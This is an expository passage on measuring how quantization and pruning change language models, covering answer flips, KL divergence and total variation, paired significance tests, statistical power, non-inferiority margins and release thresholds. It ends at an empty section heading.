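In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) counted flips in compressed language models. They quantized Llama 2 and Yi chat models with six methods and ran seven standard tests. Most scores stayed within two points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped, in a case where the score fell by 2.4 points. Compression does not always cause many flips, since one 8-bit method, GPTQ, flipped at most 1.4% of answers on MMLU. When the researchers pruned more layers or weights from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, flips rose steadily while its MMLU score barely moved. On GSM8K, an 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522%, the same as the original, although 12.4% of the answers had flipped.

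This balance is surprising at first, because changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer on a four-option question can lead to one of the two other wrong options. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's best and second-best options. Quantization changes all the probabilities a little. If the model gives B 41% and C 39%, a small change can put C ahead, but it won't displace an answer at 90%. Margins tend to be wider when a model is right than when it is wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average margin on MMLU was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

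The same model scored 63.2% on MMLU, or about 63 right answers and 37 wrong ones per 100 questions. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers, which gives 3.2 new errors per 100 questions. It also changed 13.2% of the wrong answers, or 4.9 per 100 questions, and about half of those became right, more than the one in three expected if the remaining options were equally likely. These corrections offset most of the new errors, so the score fell by only 0.8 points.

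Later work supports this account. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that the original version of Clef-flash, the smaller Cloudflare model, gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions. One 8-bit version changed answers only on those questions, which also accounted for 86% of the answers that the most disruptive 4-bit version changed. They also cite Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion and used the shrinkage to predict flip rates for 16 models to within about one point.

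The account fails for a seriously damaged model. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which tested 8-bit conversions of image classifiers, reports that when a conversion preserved accuracy, the margin predicted which answers would change, but a broken conversion changed confident answers too. A developer who sees many flips on questions that the reference model answered confidently should suspect a faulty conversion before ordinary rounding.

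### Perplexity, KL divergence and total variation

A developer can also compare the two models' probabilities directly, which needs no answer key. The oldest such measure is perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better, but perplexity is based on an average, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others, as happens with accuracy. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, its perplexity on them is 2.5. A variant that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 also has a perplexity of 2.5, although it is much worse at predicting the first token. Dutta and colleagues demonstrated this by adding random noise, centred on zero, to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 however strong the noise was, but the share of tokens for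 which the model's first choice was correct fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. They offer the noise as an analogy for quantization and don't claim that real rounding errors behave exactly like it.

KL divergence and total variation compare the variant with the reference model at each token, before any averaging, so opposite changes cannot cancel. Let $p(v)$ be the reference model's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ the variant's. Then

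$$\text{KL}=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},\qquad \text{TV}=\frac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|.$$

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero when the two distributions are identical. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it cannot exceed 1. KL divergence has no upper limit and grows very large when the variant assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

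Suppose that each model completes two sentences, one about the capital of Australia and one about the capital of France.

| Next token | Reference | Variant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Paris** | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| **Lyon** | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| **Marseille** | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In both sentences 8% of the probability has moved from the first token to the second, so total variation is 0.08. KL is 0.014 nats for Australia and 0.033 for France. Only the Australian answer has changed, from Canberra to Sydney, even though its KL is less than half as large.

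The top token can change only if the total variation (TV) is at least half the gap between its probability and its rival's, because the top token can lose at most TV and the rival can gain at most TV. For Australia the gap is 0.10, so the top token could change at a TV of 0.08. For France the gap is 0.84, so the top token cannot change unless TV reaches 0.42.

These measures can detect changes that flip counts miss. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Both answered "True" every time and scored 62.2% at every level of quantization, with no flips, so a developer could have concluded that the compression was lossless. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, but the scores behind its yes and no answers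 had shifted further than in the 8-bit version.

A compressed model can diverge widely from the original without giving many more wrong answers. Qamar and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Teuken-7B lost 0.2 points on a test of physical common sense, with a flip rate of 4.8% and a total variation of 0.56. They measured total variation over the whole vocabulary at the end of the prompt but counted flips only between the offered answers, so much of the probability may have moved between tokens that played no part in choosing an answer.

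When a variant is very close to the original, the KL measurement can be wrong. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, on two 8-bit models. At 16-bit precision, the function understated the average KL by 19.0% and 4.4%, and gave impossible negative values for up to 30% of tokens. The serving software also adds noise. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) puts this noise at about 0.2 nats over a 768-token sequence when the low-level code differs between runs, so a smaller difference between two such runs can't show whether the weights differ.

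### How many tokens does a given divergence change?

Reports on compressed models often give a KL value, but it is hard to tell what a value such as 0.05 nats means in practice. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) studied 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning, layer removal and random noise. Almeida Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text, compared their probabilities at every position and checked whether the top token had changed. This measure counts every changed token, whether or not the new one is better, so it is broader than a count of flips between right and wrong answers.

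The share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of the top tokens changed. KL allows no such direct reading, because the number of changes follows its square root:

1. Compression shifts each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, by a small amount of typical size $\varepsilon$.
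2. The gap between the top two logits shifts by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.
3. The top token changes if the shift closes the gap completely. Only positions with a gap of about $\varepsilon$ or less are at risk, and for small shifts the number of such positions is proportional to $\varepsilon$. About half of the shifts widen the gap and do no harm, which halves the number of changes but leaves it proportional to $\varepsilon$.
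4. KL is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so "no change" is the bottom of a smooth curve. Near its bottom, such a curve rises with the square of the distance. KL is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.
5. It follows that $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and so is the share of changed tokens. Total variation is already proportional to $\varepsilon$ and needs no square root.

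Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. One of Almeida Felicio's results shows this for Google's Gemma 3. Training the model to tolerate 4-bit rounding reduced KL to 29–57% of its level under ordinary 4-bit rounding, but the number of changed tokens fell only to 55–77%, close to the square roots of those figures.

The square root also explains why the same average KL can correspond to different numbers of changed tokens on different texts. Reports average KL over all tokens, so a reader can only take the root of the average. Suppose every token in one 100-token text has a KL of 0.01, while in another, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the other 96 have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the roots of the individual values add up to 10 in the first and 2 in the second, so one would expect five times as many changes in the first. School mathematics solutions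 resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few carry most of the divergence. Ordinary prose is closer to the first. Across models and texts, the factor that converts $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ into changed tokens varied fourfold.

This matters when comparing two reports. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, the one with the lower KL almost always had a lower rate of changed tokens. When both the model and the text differed, ranking by KL gave the wrong order for 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

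The near-equality with total variation is an empirical pattern, and the guarantee about gaps would allow several times more changes than compressed models show. The near-equality held for 37 of 38 ready-made or realistically quantized versions of three new models, although one model's median ratio on computer code was 0.91. The square-root rule becomes less accurate above about 0.25 nats and fails at 2 bits per weight, where nearly every top token changes. Almeida Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and says the relation must be checked on them before anyone relies on it.

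### Does a smaller divergence mean a better model?

Someone who wants to run a popular open model on a home computer may find hundreds of quantized versions online. Benchmarking them all takes a lot of computation, so many people choose the one with the lowest KL. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) tested this practice by comparing each version's KL with its average score on tests of programming, mathematics, following instructions and using tools. It covered 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model from Mistral.

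Across all versions, those with lower KL tended to score higher. The rank correlation between KL and score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Among the versions closest to the original, it was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, neither distinguishable from chance. The strong overall correlations came mostly from heavily compressed versions that were visibly worse. Among the near-original versions, perplexity and the share of matching top tokens predicted scores no better than KL did.

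An identity explains how this can happen. Among $N$ items, let $g$ be the number that go from wrong to right and $d$ the number of negative flips. The total number of flips is $F=g+d$, and the share that are improvements is $f=g/F$. Then $g=fF$ and $d=(1-f)F$, so

$$\text{score change}=\frac{g-d}{N}=\frac{fF-(1-f)F}{N}=\frac{F\,(2f-1)}{N}.$$

In the 1,000-item example, 40 of the 100 flips were improvements. With $f=0.4$, the formula gives $100\times(0.8-1)/1000=-0.02$, the two-point drop. A variant with 300 flips would keep its score if half were improvements, while one with 10 flips, all negative, would lose a point. Nikolić and colleagues call $F$ the volume of disagreement and $f$ its direction. Among the near-original Qwen versions, KL correlated with volume at 0.94 but showed no clear relation to direction.

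Blagojevich and Sunderland's counts show both quantities at work. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model and format | Got worse | Got better | Net change | Share of flips that improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clef-flash, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 83 | 82 | −1 | 50% |
| Clef-flash, 8-bit (FP8) | 193 | 129 | −64 | 40% |
| Clef-flash, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 527 | 413 | −114 | 44% |
| Clef-flash, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 769 | 472 | −297 | 38% |
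| Clef, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 126 | 104 | −22 | 45% |
| Clef, 8-bit (FP8) | 241 | 208 | −33 | 46% |
| Clef, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | −6 | 50% |
| Clef, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 762 | 560 | −202 | 42% |

The 4-bit Q4_K_M version of Clef had almost twice as many flips as the FP8 version, but it lost fewer correct answers overall because its flips were split almost evenly between wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong.

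A model's score can depend far more on whether its outputs change for better or worse than on how much they change. Almeida Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways, adjusted to give the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also takes each weight's inputs into account, raised it by 4.8 points.

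The zero correlation for Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 17 versions and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.54. The researchers also defined the near-original group using a KL cutoff below which the correlation was not significant, so the result partly follows from how they chose the group. They repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score and got correlations of −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral, but restricting the range of scores also tends to weaken a correlation. Scores in the first Qwen group ranged only from 0.707 to 0.731. If much of that spread is noise in the benchmarks, no measure could rank the versions reliably. Nikolić and colleagues report that they found no detectable signal, which does not show that there is none.

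They also have a commercial interest, since their company, ByteShape, publishes quantized models. One of ByteShape's versions scored highest in the near-original Qwen group, with a KL six times that of the closest version. This interest doesn't make the finding wrong, and the identity is true regardless of who derives it.

### Must a replacement give the same answers?

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be judged by its distance from the original as well as by its score, because it is supposed to be a drop-in replacement. Even if as many answers flip from wrong to right as from right to wrong, some users get worse answers than before. A high flip rate may also be a sign of problems on tasks outside the test. They had GPT-4 grade the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and six quantized versions of it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. All six quantized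 versions scored 0.2 to 0.6 points out of ten below the original, although their MMLU scores were within a percentage point of the original's. When asked to start every sentence with an A, one 4-bit version produced sentences with the second word capitalized instead.

This evidence has limits. Several quantized versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise could explain part of the larger model's drop. The researchers chose their ten examples from about 30 with similar problems, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. They also call flips "only a warning" and accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely matches the intended use.

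Nikolić and colleagues argue, however, that once a variant is close to the original, its distance from the original is a poor guide to its quality. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a variant that writes different code is not necessarily worse at programming. For each programming problem that exactly one of two quantized models solved, they picked the model with the lower KL on that problem. In five pairings, this method picked the successful model only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Some flips also occur without any change to the model. Restarting the server with an unchanged 4-bit Clef model altered up to 22 of 2,400 answers, though quantization itself altered 136. On this view, flips indicate harm only when more of them introduce errors than correct them.

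Measuring direction requires an answer key, whereas total variation can be computed on any text, including users' real requests in languages that have no benchmark. For example, it can show that a variant's behavior differs unusually in Hungarian, and a developer can then have a Hungarian speaker read some of the answers.

The right measure depends on how the output is used. Exact agreement matters most when other software or earlier decisions depend on it. If an insurer has had its claims-sorting model audited, a variant that moves 3% of claims to a different category may need a new audit, even if it is equally accurate. Speculative decoding is an extreme case. To save time, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. Under the usual rule of always taking the top token, the large model rejects any draft token that differs from its own choice, however sensible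 that token is. Almeida Felicio found that total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%.

Accuracy is the better guide when each request stands alone and someone can check the result. A programmer who runs every generated function against tests has little reason to care whether the previous model would have written it differently. The same goes for a person choosing a model for the first time, who has no old answers to preserve. For them, a low KL helps to rule out damaged versions, and benchmarks on the intended tasks should decide among the remaining ones. Many products fall in between, such as a customer service model that may reword its replies but should not start giving a different refund deadline.

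Fine-tuning complicates the argument because the developer wants some answers to change. If a variant's answers on the target task are identical to the reference model's, the fine-tuning has failed. On other tasks, a large divergence is a useful sign of where to look for regressions, but the reference model's answer is not always better.

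## How large must a drop be before a test can detect it?

In the 1,000-item example, the variant lost 60 correct answers and gained 40, so its score fell from 76% to 74%. The variant may be worse, or the two models may be equally good and the variant lost more correct answers than it gained by chance. In the second case, another 1,000 items of the same kind might show no drop. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how much scores vary by chance alone.

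### Why identical runs differ

Even at a temperature of zero, a model often answers the same prompt differently on different runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which many models run. Just above 1, the numbers in this format are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and then adding 0.0027 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding that to 1 gives 1.0078.

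A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. Even the same software library may split a sum differently when the batch size changes (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). On a shared server, the batch size changes with the number of people using it. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers these changes in batch size the main reason that hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt. Specially written low-level code can keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, so that the outputs match exactly.

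These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A model that reasons at length encounters many such near-ties. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was 9.15 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. Doing the calculations in 32-bit precision removed almost all of this variation.

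Higher temperatures add much more noise. In *LLM regression testing*, a post for the software company Verne, Arnob (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7. Its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. At temperature zero, only one problem changed its result across five runs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) sampled an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on each of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, also at 0.7. The two answers were both right or both wrong on only 31 of the problems.

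Repeating a run removes only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which arises because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score. A developer can reduce prediction noise by running each question several times and averaging, but only adding questions reduces data noise.

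### Comparing the models item by item

People often compare two models by putting an error bar on each score and checking whether the bars overlap. For scores of 76% and 74% on 1,000 items, the 95% error bars are about ±2.6 and ±2.7 points. They overlap over most of their length, so the 2-point drop looks like noise.

This method ignores the fact that both models answer the same items. Much of each error bar reflects the chance that the battery is unusually easy or hard, but an easy battery raises both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference between the two models on each question. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable when a developer treats their scores as independent. Comparing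 them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

For right-or-wrong answers, the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a suitable test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, a study by Amazon researchers presented at the ICLR conference, adapted it to detect degraded language models. Their exact one-sided version works as follows:

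1. Run both models on the same items and mark every answer right or wrong.
2. Set aside the items that both models got right or both got wrong. These add the same amount to both scores, so they cannot explain a difference. In the example this leaves 100 of the 1,000 items.
3. Count the losses, $b=60$, and the gains, $c=40$.
4. Suppose that the variant is exactly as accurate as the reference model. Each flip is then equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss.
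5. Calculate the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 100 tosses:

$$p=\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{100}\approx 0.028$$

6. Compare this p-value with a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 0.05.

If the two models were equally accurate, a result this bad would occur about 3% of the time, so the drop is statistically significant by the usual threshold. A test that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of 0.15 on the same answers, so the developer would probably dismiss the drop.

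The test is one-sided because it checks only for a loss. A two-sided test, which also checks for improvement, would double the p-value to 0.057, just above the threshold. A one-sided test is reasonable for regression testing, but the developer has to choose it before seeing the results.

Repeated runs need different treatment. If a developer runs each item ten times and enters the results as ten separate items, the p-value shrinks even if the repeats were identical and added no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each item's score over its runs and subtract one model's average from the other's. They then randomly reverse the sign of each item's difference many thousands of times and count how often this produces a drop at least as large as the real one. This also works for graded scores, such as how closely an answer matches a human-written one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common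 misconceptions, the method gave a p-value of 0.00001 for a 4-bit Llama model, compared with 0.042 when the same scores were reduced to right or wrong.

Reworded copies of a question, like those in CapTrack, are not independent items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Error bars that are too narrow make harmless variants look worse than they are.

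### How many items does it take?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a drop of a given size. For the one-sided test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues give this approximation:

$$\text{power}=1-\Phi\!\left(1.645-\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{p_{\text{flip}}}}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the true drop, $N$ the number of items, $p_{\text{flip}}$ the flip rate, and $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

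With 1,000 items and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error of the drop is $\sqrt{0.1/1000}=0.01$, or one point. An observed drop is significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.6 points. If the true drop is also 1.6 points, the observed drop will miss this threshold about half the time. For 80% power, the true drop must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.5 points. The test would detect a true drop of 2 points 64% of the time and a drop of half a point 13% of the time.

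Solving the formula for $N$ gives the number of items needed for 80% power:

| True drop | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,370 |
| 0.5 points | 12,370 | 24,730 | 49,460 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items. A higher flip rate also increases the number of items needed, because a net loss of 20 answers stands out more among 50 flips than among 200. A developer can't calculate the flip rate from the two scores, so they need a small pilot run or results from similar variants to estimate it before choosing the size of a battery.

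The table also shows why a large battery can miss a loss in one ability. A battery of 20,000 items spread over 40 tasks has only 500 per task. With 10% flips, it can reliably detect an overall drop of about 0.6 points, but a drop in a single task must reach about 3.5 points to be detected as reliably.

Repeating runs makes smaller changes detectable when much of the noise comes from sampling. Arnob estimated that one run of the 150 mathematics problems could reliably detect only changes of at least 8.15 points, and that five repeats would lower this minimum to 3.6 points. With 500 problems and ten repeats, the estimated minimum would be 1.4 points.

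### What the test flagged

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on six benchmarks with 25,282 items, covering reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction following. They left out mathematics for the larger Llama model, which scored near zero there because the software could not read its answers. The table shows some of their results for all benchmarks combined. A negative drop is an improvement.

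| Model and change | Losses | Gains | Drop (points) | Flip rate | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, same command again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, one GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | −0.01 | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B, older GPU type | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
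| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 4-bit weights | 9,383 | 1,380 | 39.46 | 53.1% | below 0.00001 |

The first three changes and a fourth, a switch of serving software, should not degrade the model. Each still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers, and the test flagged none of the four changes. When the researchers only repeated the command, every flip came from the two benchmarks on which the model writes out its answer, and 6.6% of the mathematics results changed.

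The test can distinguish between variants with similar flip rates, such as an 8-bit cache and 8-bit floating-point weights. While generating text, a model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and compressing this cache saves memory. On the 8-billion-parameter model, compressing the cache caused about as many flips as using the 8-bit weights. Losses and gains balanced with those weights, but losses outnumbered gains by 199 with the compressed cache.

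Several 8-bit variants passed, including a version of Mistral Small, but not all did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.61 points with 8-bit integers, far more than chance would explain. Compressing its cache lowered its score by 0.29 points, which is close to the limit of what a battery of this size can detect. According to the power formula, the test would miss a true drop of that size more than a third of the time.

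The 39-point fall of the 4-bit 70B model was large enough to detect without a statistical test, but it still had to be explained. When the researchers spot-checked the same file in different serving software, the loss was much less severe, which pointed to a bug in the first program. A p-value can show that chance is an unlikely cause of a drop, but not whether the cause is the weights, the software or the grader. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with exactly the same output. If a developer had graded the reference model by one rule and the variant by the other, testing more items would only have made the false result look more certain.

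### Combining several tasks

A battery contains many tasks, and the developer usually needs one decision. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach it.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all tasks and treats them as one large task. It works best when a change lowers performance a little on every task. With the 8-bit cache on the smaller Llama model, the pooled p-value was 0.00002, compared with 0.0004 and 0.0009 for the other two methods. But a large task with no loss can hide a serious loss on a small task.

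The largest-drop test uses the task with the strongest evidence of a loss. It scores each task by subtracting gains from losses and dividing by the square root of the number of flips, then takes the highest score. The highest of several random numbers tends to be large even when the model hasn't got worse, so the software simulates coin tosses for all the tasks many times and counts how often the simulated maximum is at least as large as the real one. The test works best when the damage is confined to one task.

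Fisher's method, the third option, first calculates a p-value $p_i$ for each of the $T$ tasks and then combines them:

$$\chi^2=-2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

If the variant is no worse on any task, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value. Either several moderately low p-values or a single very low one can provide strong evidence of a drop. In simulations with up to 20 tasks, Fisher's method ranked between the other two methods, both when every task got slightly worse and when only one did.

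The three tests can disagree, as they did for a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights. It had 577 losses and 549 gains over all tasks, but 17 losses and only 4 gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the largest-drop test gave 0.014 and Fisher's method gave 0.013.

Kübler and colleagues flag a variant if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, so this one counts as degraded. This rule raises the false-alarm rate to as much as 15% in theory, though the rate was lower in their simulations. They also tested 13 compressed Llama and Mistral variants. Even if compression had harmed none of them, there would be about a one-in-six chance that a single test on each would give at least one p-value this low. It therefore makes sense to test the variant on more graduate-level science questions before rejecting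 it.

Splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry doesn't change the pooled result but can change the other two, so the developer should decide how to divide the battery in advance. None of the methods will reliably find a loss confined to a small group of items within a task.

### "No significant drop" is not "no drop"

Suppose a variant has 50 losses and 50 gains on 1,000 items. The scores are tied, so the test finds no evidence of a drop. But the standard error is one point, so the result is still compatible with a true drop of up to about 1.6 points. A p-value above 0.05 may just mean that the battery had too few items, so a developer could make almost any variant pass by using a very small battery.

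A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the variant. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest drop that would be acceptable, then calculates

$$\text{upper bound}=\hat\delta+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{flip}}-\hat\delta^2}{N}},$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the observed drop. The variant passes only if the upper bound is below the margin. A variant that really is worse by the full margin would pass about 5% of the time. With a 10% flip rate and a margin of 2 points, the two kinds of test can give any combination of answers:

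| Items | Losses | Gains | Observed drop | p-value for a drop | Upper bound | Within the margin? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 300 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.57 | 3.0 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 3.6 | Not shown |
| 20,000 | 1,050 | 950 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Yes |

In the last row the variant is almost certainly worse, but by less than a point. The 8-bit cache on the smaller Llama model is a real example. Its observed drop of 0.79 points has an upper bound of about 1.1, so it fails a test for any loss but passes one that allows a 2-point drop. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports the same pattern between the two languages. McNemar's test detected a difference for four models, but all the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the chosen margin of 10.

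The number of items needed depends on the distance between the true drop and the margin. With a 2-point margin and 10% of items flipping, a variant exactly as good as the reference model needs about 1,550 items for an 80% chance of passing. A variant that is one point worse, which the margin allows, needs about 6,200.

Singh used published item-by-item results to calculate how many items a benchmark needs at this 2-point margin. Typical compressed models required 749 items on GPQA, 1,184 on GSM8K and 2,164 on MMLU. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer items because compression flipped fewer of its answers. These numbers are correct for a one-sided test of whether the variant is more than 2 points worse, which is what matters for a regression. Singh presents them as the numbers needed to show that two scores differ by less than 2 points in either direction, but that takes about 1.4 times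 as many items at 80% power.

In practice few developers state a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims, from research papers, model cards and software documentation, that a compressed model was as good as the original. None was based on a margin set in advance, and none came with the item-by-item results that others would need to check it. Still, ten of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess were based on enough test items for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, so the claims may well be true. Results were less clear in a wider set of 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points was found in 69% of the comparisons for older community-made versions and 78% of those for newer releases by Red Hat, a software company.

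Choosing a margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and statistics can't settle that. For a service that answers a million questions a day, a 2-point drop means up to 20,000 more wrong answers a day. A developer publishing results for people with different needs could follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the smallest margin that the data support. For the 50–50 tie, this would be 1.6 points, and each reader could decide whether that is small enough.

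A finding of no difference is also more convincing if the same test can detect a known loss. Kaplan included two versions of Qwen that were deliberately degraded by skipping some layers and had done worse in earlier experiments. A language model rated every answer from 1 to 7. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, though they were about twice as large as predicted. On the same 220 prompts, a 4-bit version stayed within the preset margin of 0.3 rating points. Kaplan also compared the original model with itself, once directly and once through a sampling method that in theory leaves its outputs unchanged. The second comparison exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like quality losses.

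### Fixed limits such as "no more than 2%"

Many teams skip the test and reject any variant whose score falls by more than a set amount. This rule is easy to explain, but its reliability depends on the size of the battery. If the limit is 2 points, a variant that is exactly as good as the original will be rejected about 13% of the time with 200 items and 20 flips, but less than 2% of the time with 1,000 items and 100 flips. A variant that is truly 2 points worse will pass about half the time with any number of items.

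Among the 45 possible pairs of Arnob's identical runs, ten differed by at least 3 points, so a 3-point rule would have given a false alarm for 22% of them. A paired test on the individual problems detected no change in any pair.

Kübler and colleagues compared their test with two limits, a drop of more than 2 points and a flip rate of at least 5%, both based loosely on remarks by Dutta and colleagues. The 2-point limit missed both compressed caches and the 4-bit Llama 8B model, which had lost 1.73 points. The flip limit rejected the 8-bit floating-point version, whose score had not fallen. That version's 2,201 flipped answers would still matter to a developer who needs a drop-in replacement.

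Some release systems combine a test with a fixed limit. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly trains a small model on tasks it generates itself. A new version replaces the current one only if it shows an improvement on a paired test and its accuracy falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier test set. The system thus requires stronger evidence of gains than of losses. If a test set has only 100 items and 10% of them flip between right and wrong, a new version that is truly 7 points worse will pass the 5-point limit about one time in four.

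*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a release check for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, instead estimates the probability that the true drop exceeds 3 points. By default, it blocks the release if this probability is at least 80%, asks for human review if it is at least 50% but below 80%, and approves the release if it is lower. Unlike a fixed limit, this method accounts for uncertainty. However, the defaults would approve a version with a 45% chance of a drop over 3 points, whereas a non-inferiority test with the same margin would require that chance to be about 5% or less.

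Small losses can also add up if the limit applies only to the latest change. With a 2-point limit, four successive updates could each lose 1.9 points and pass, for a total loss of 7.6 points.

### Testing many variants

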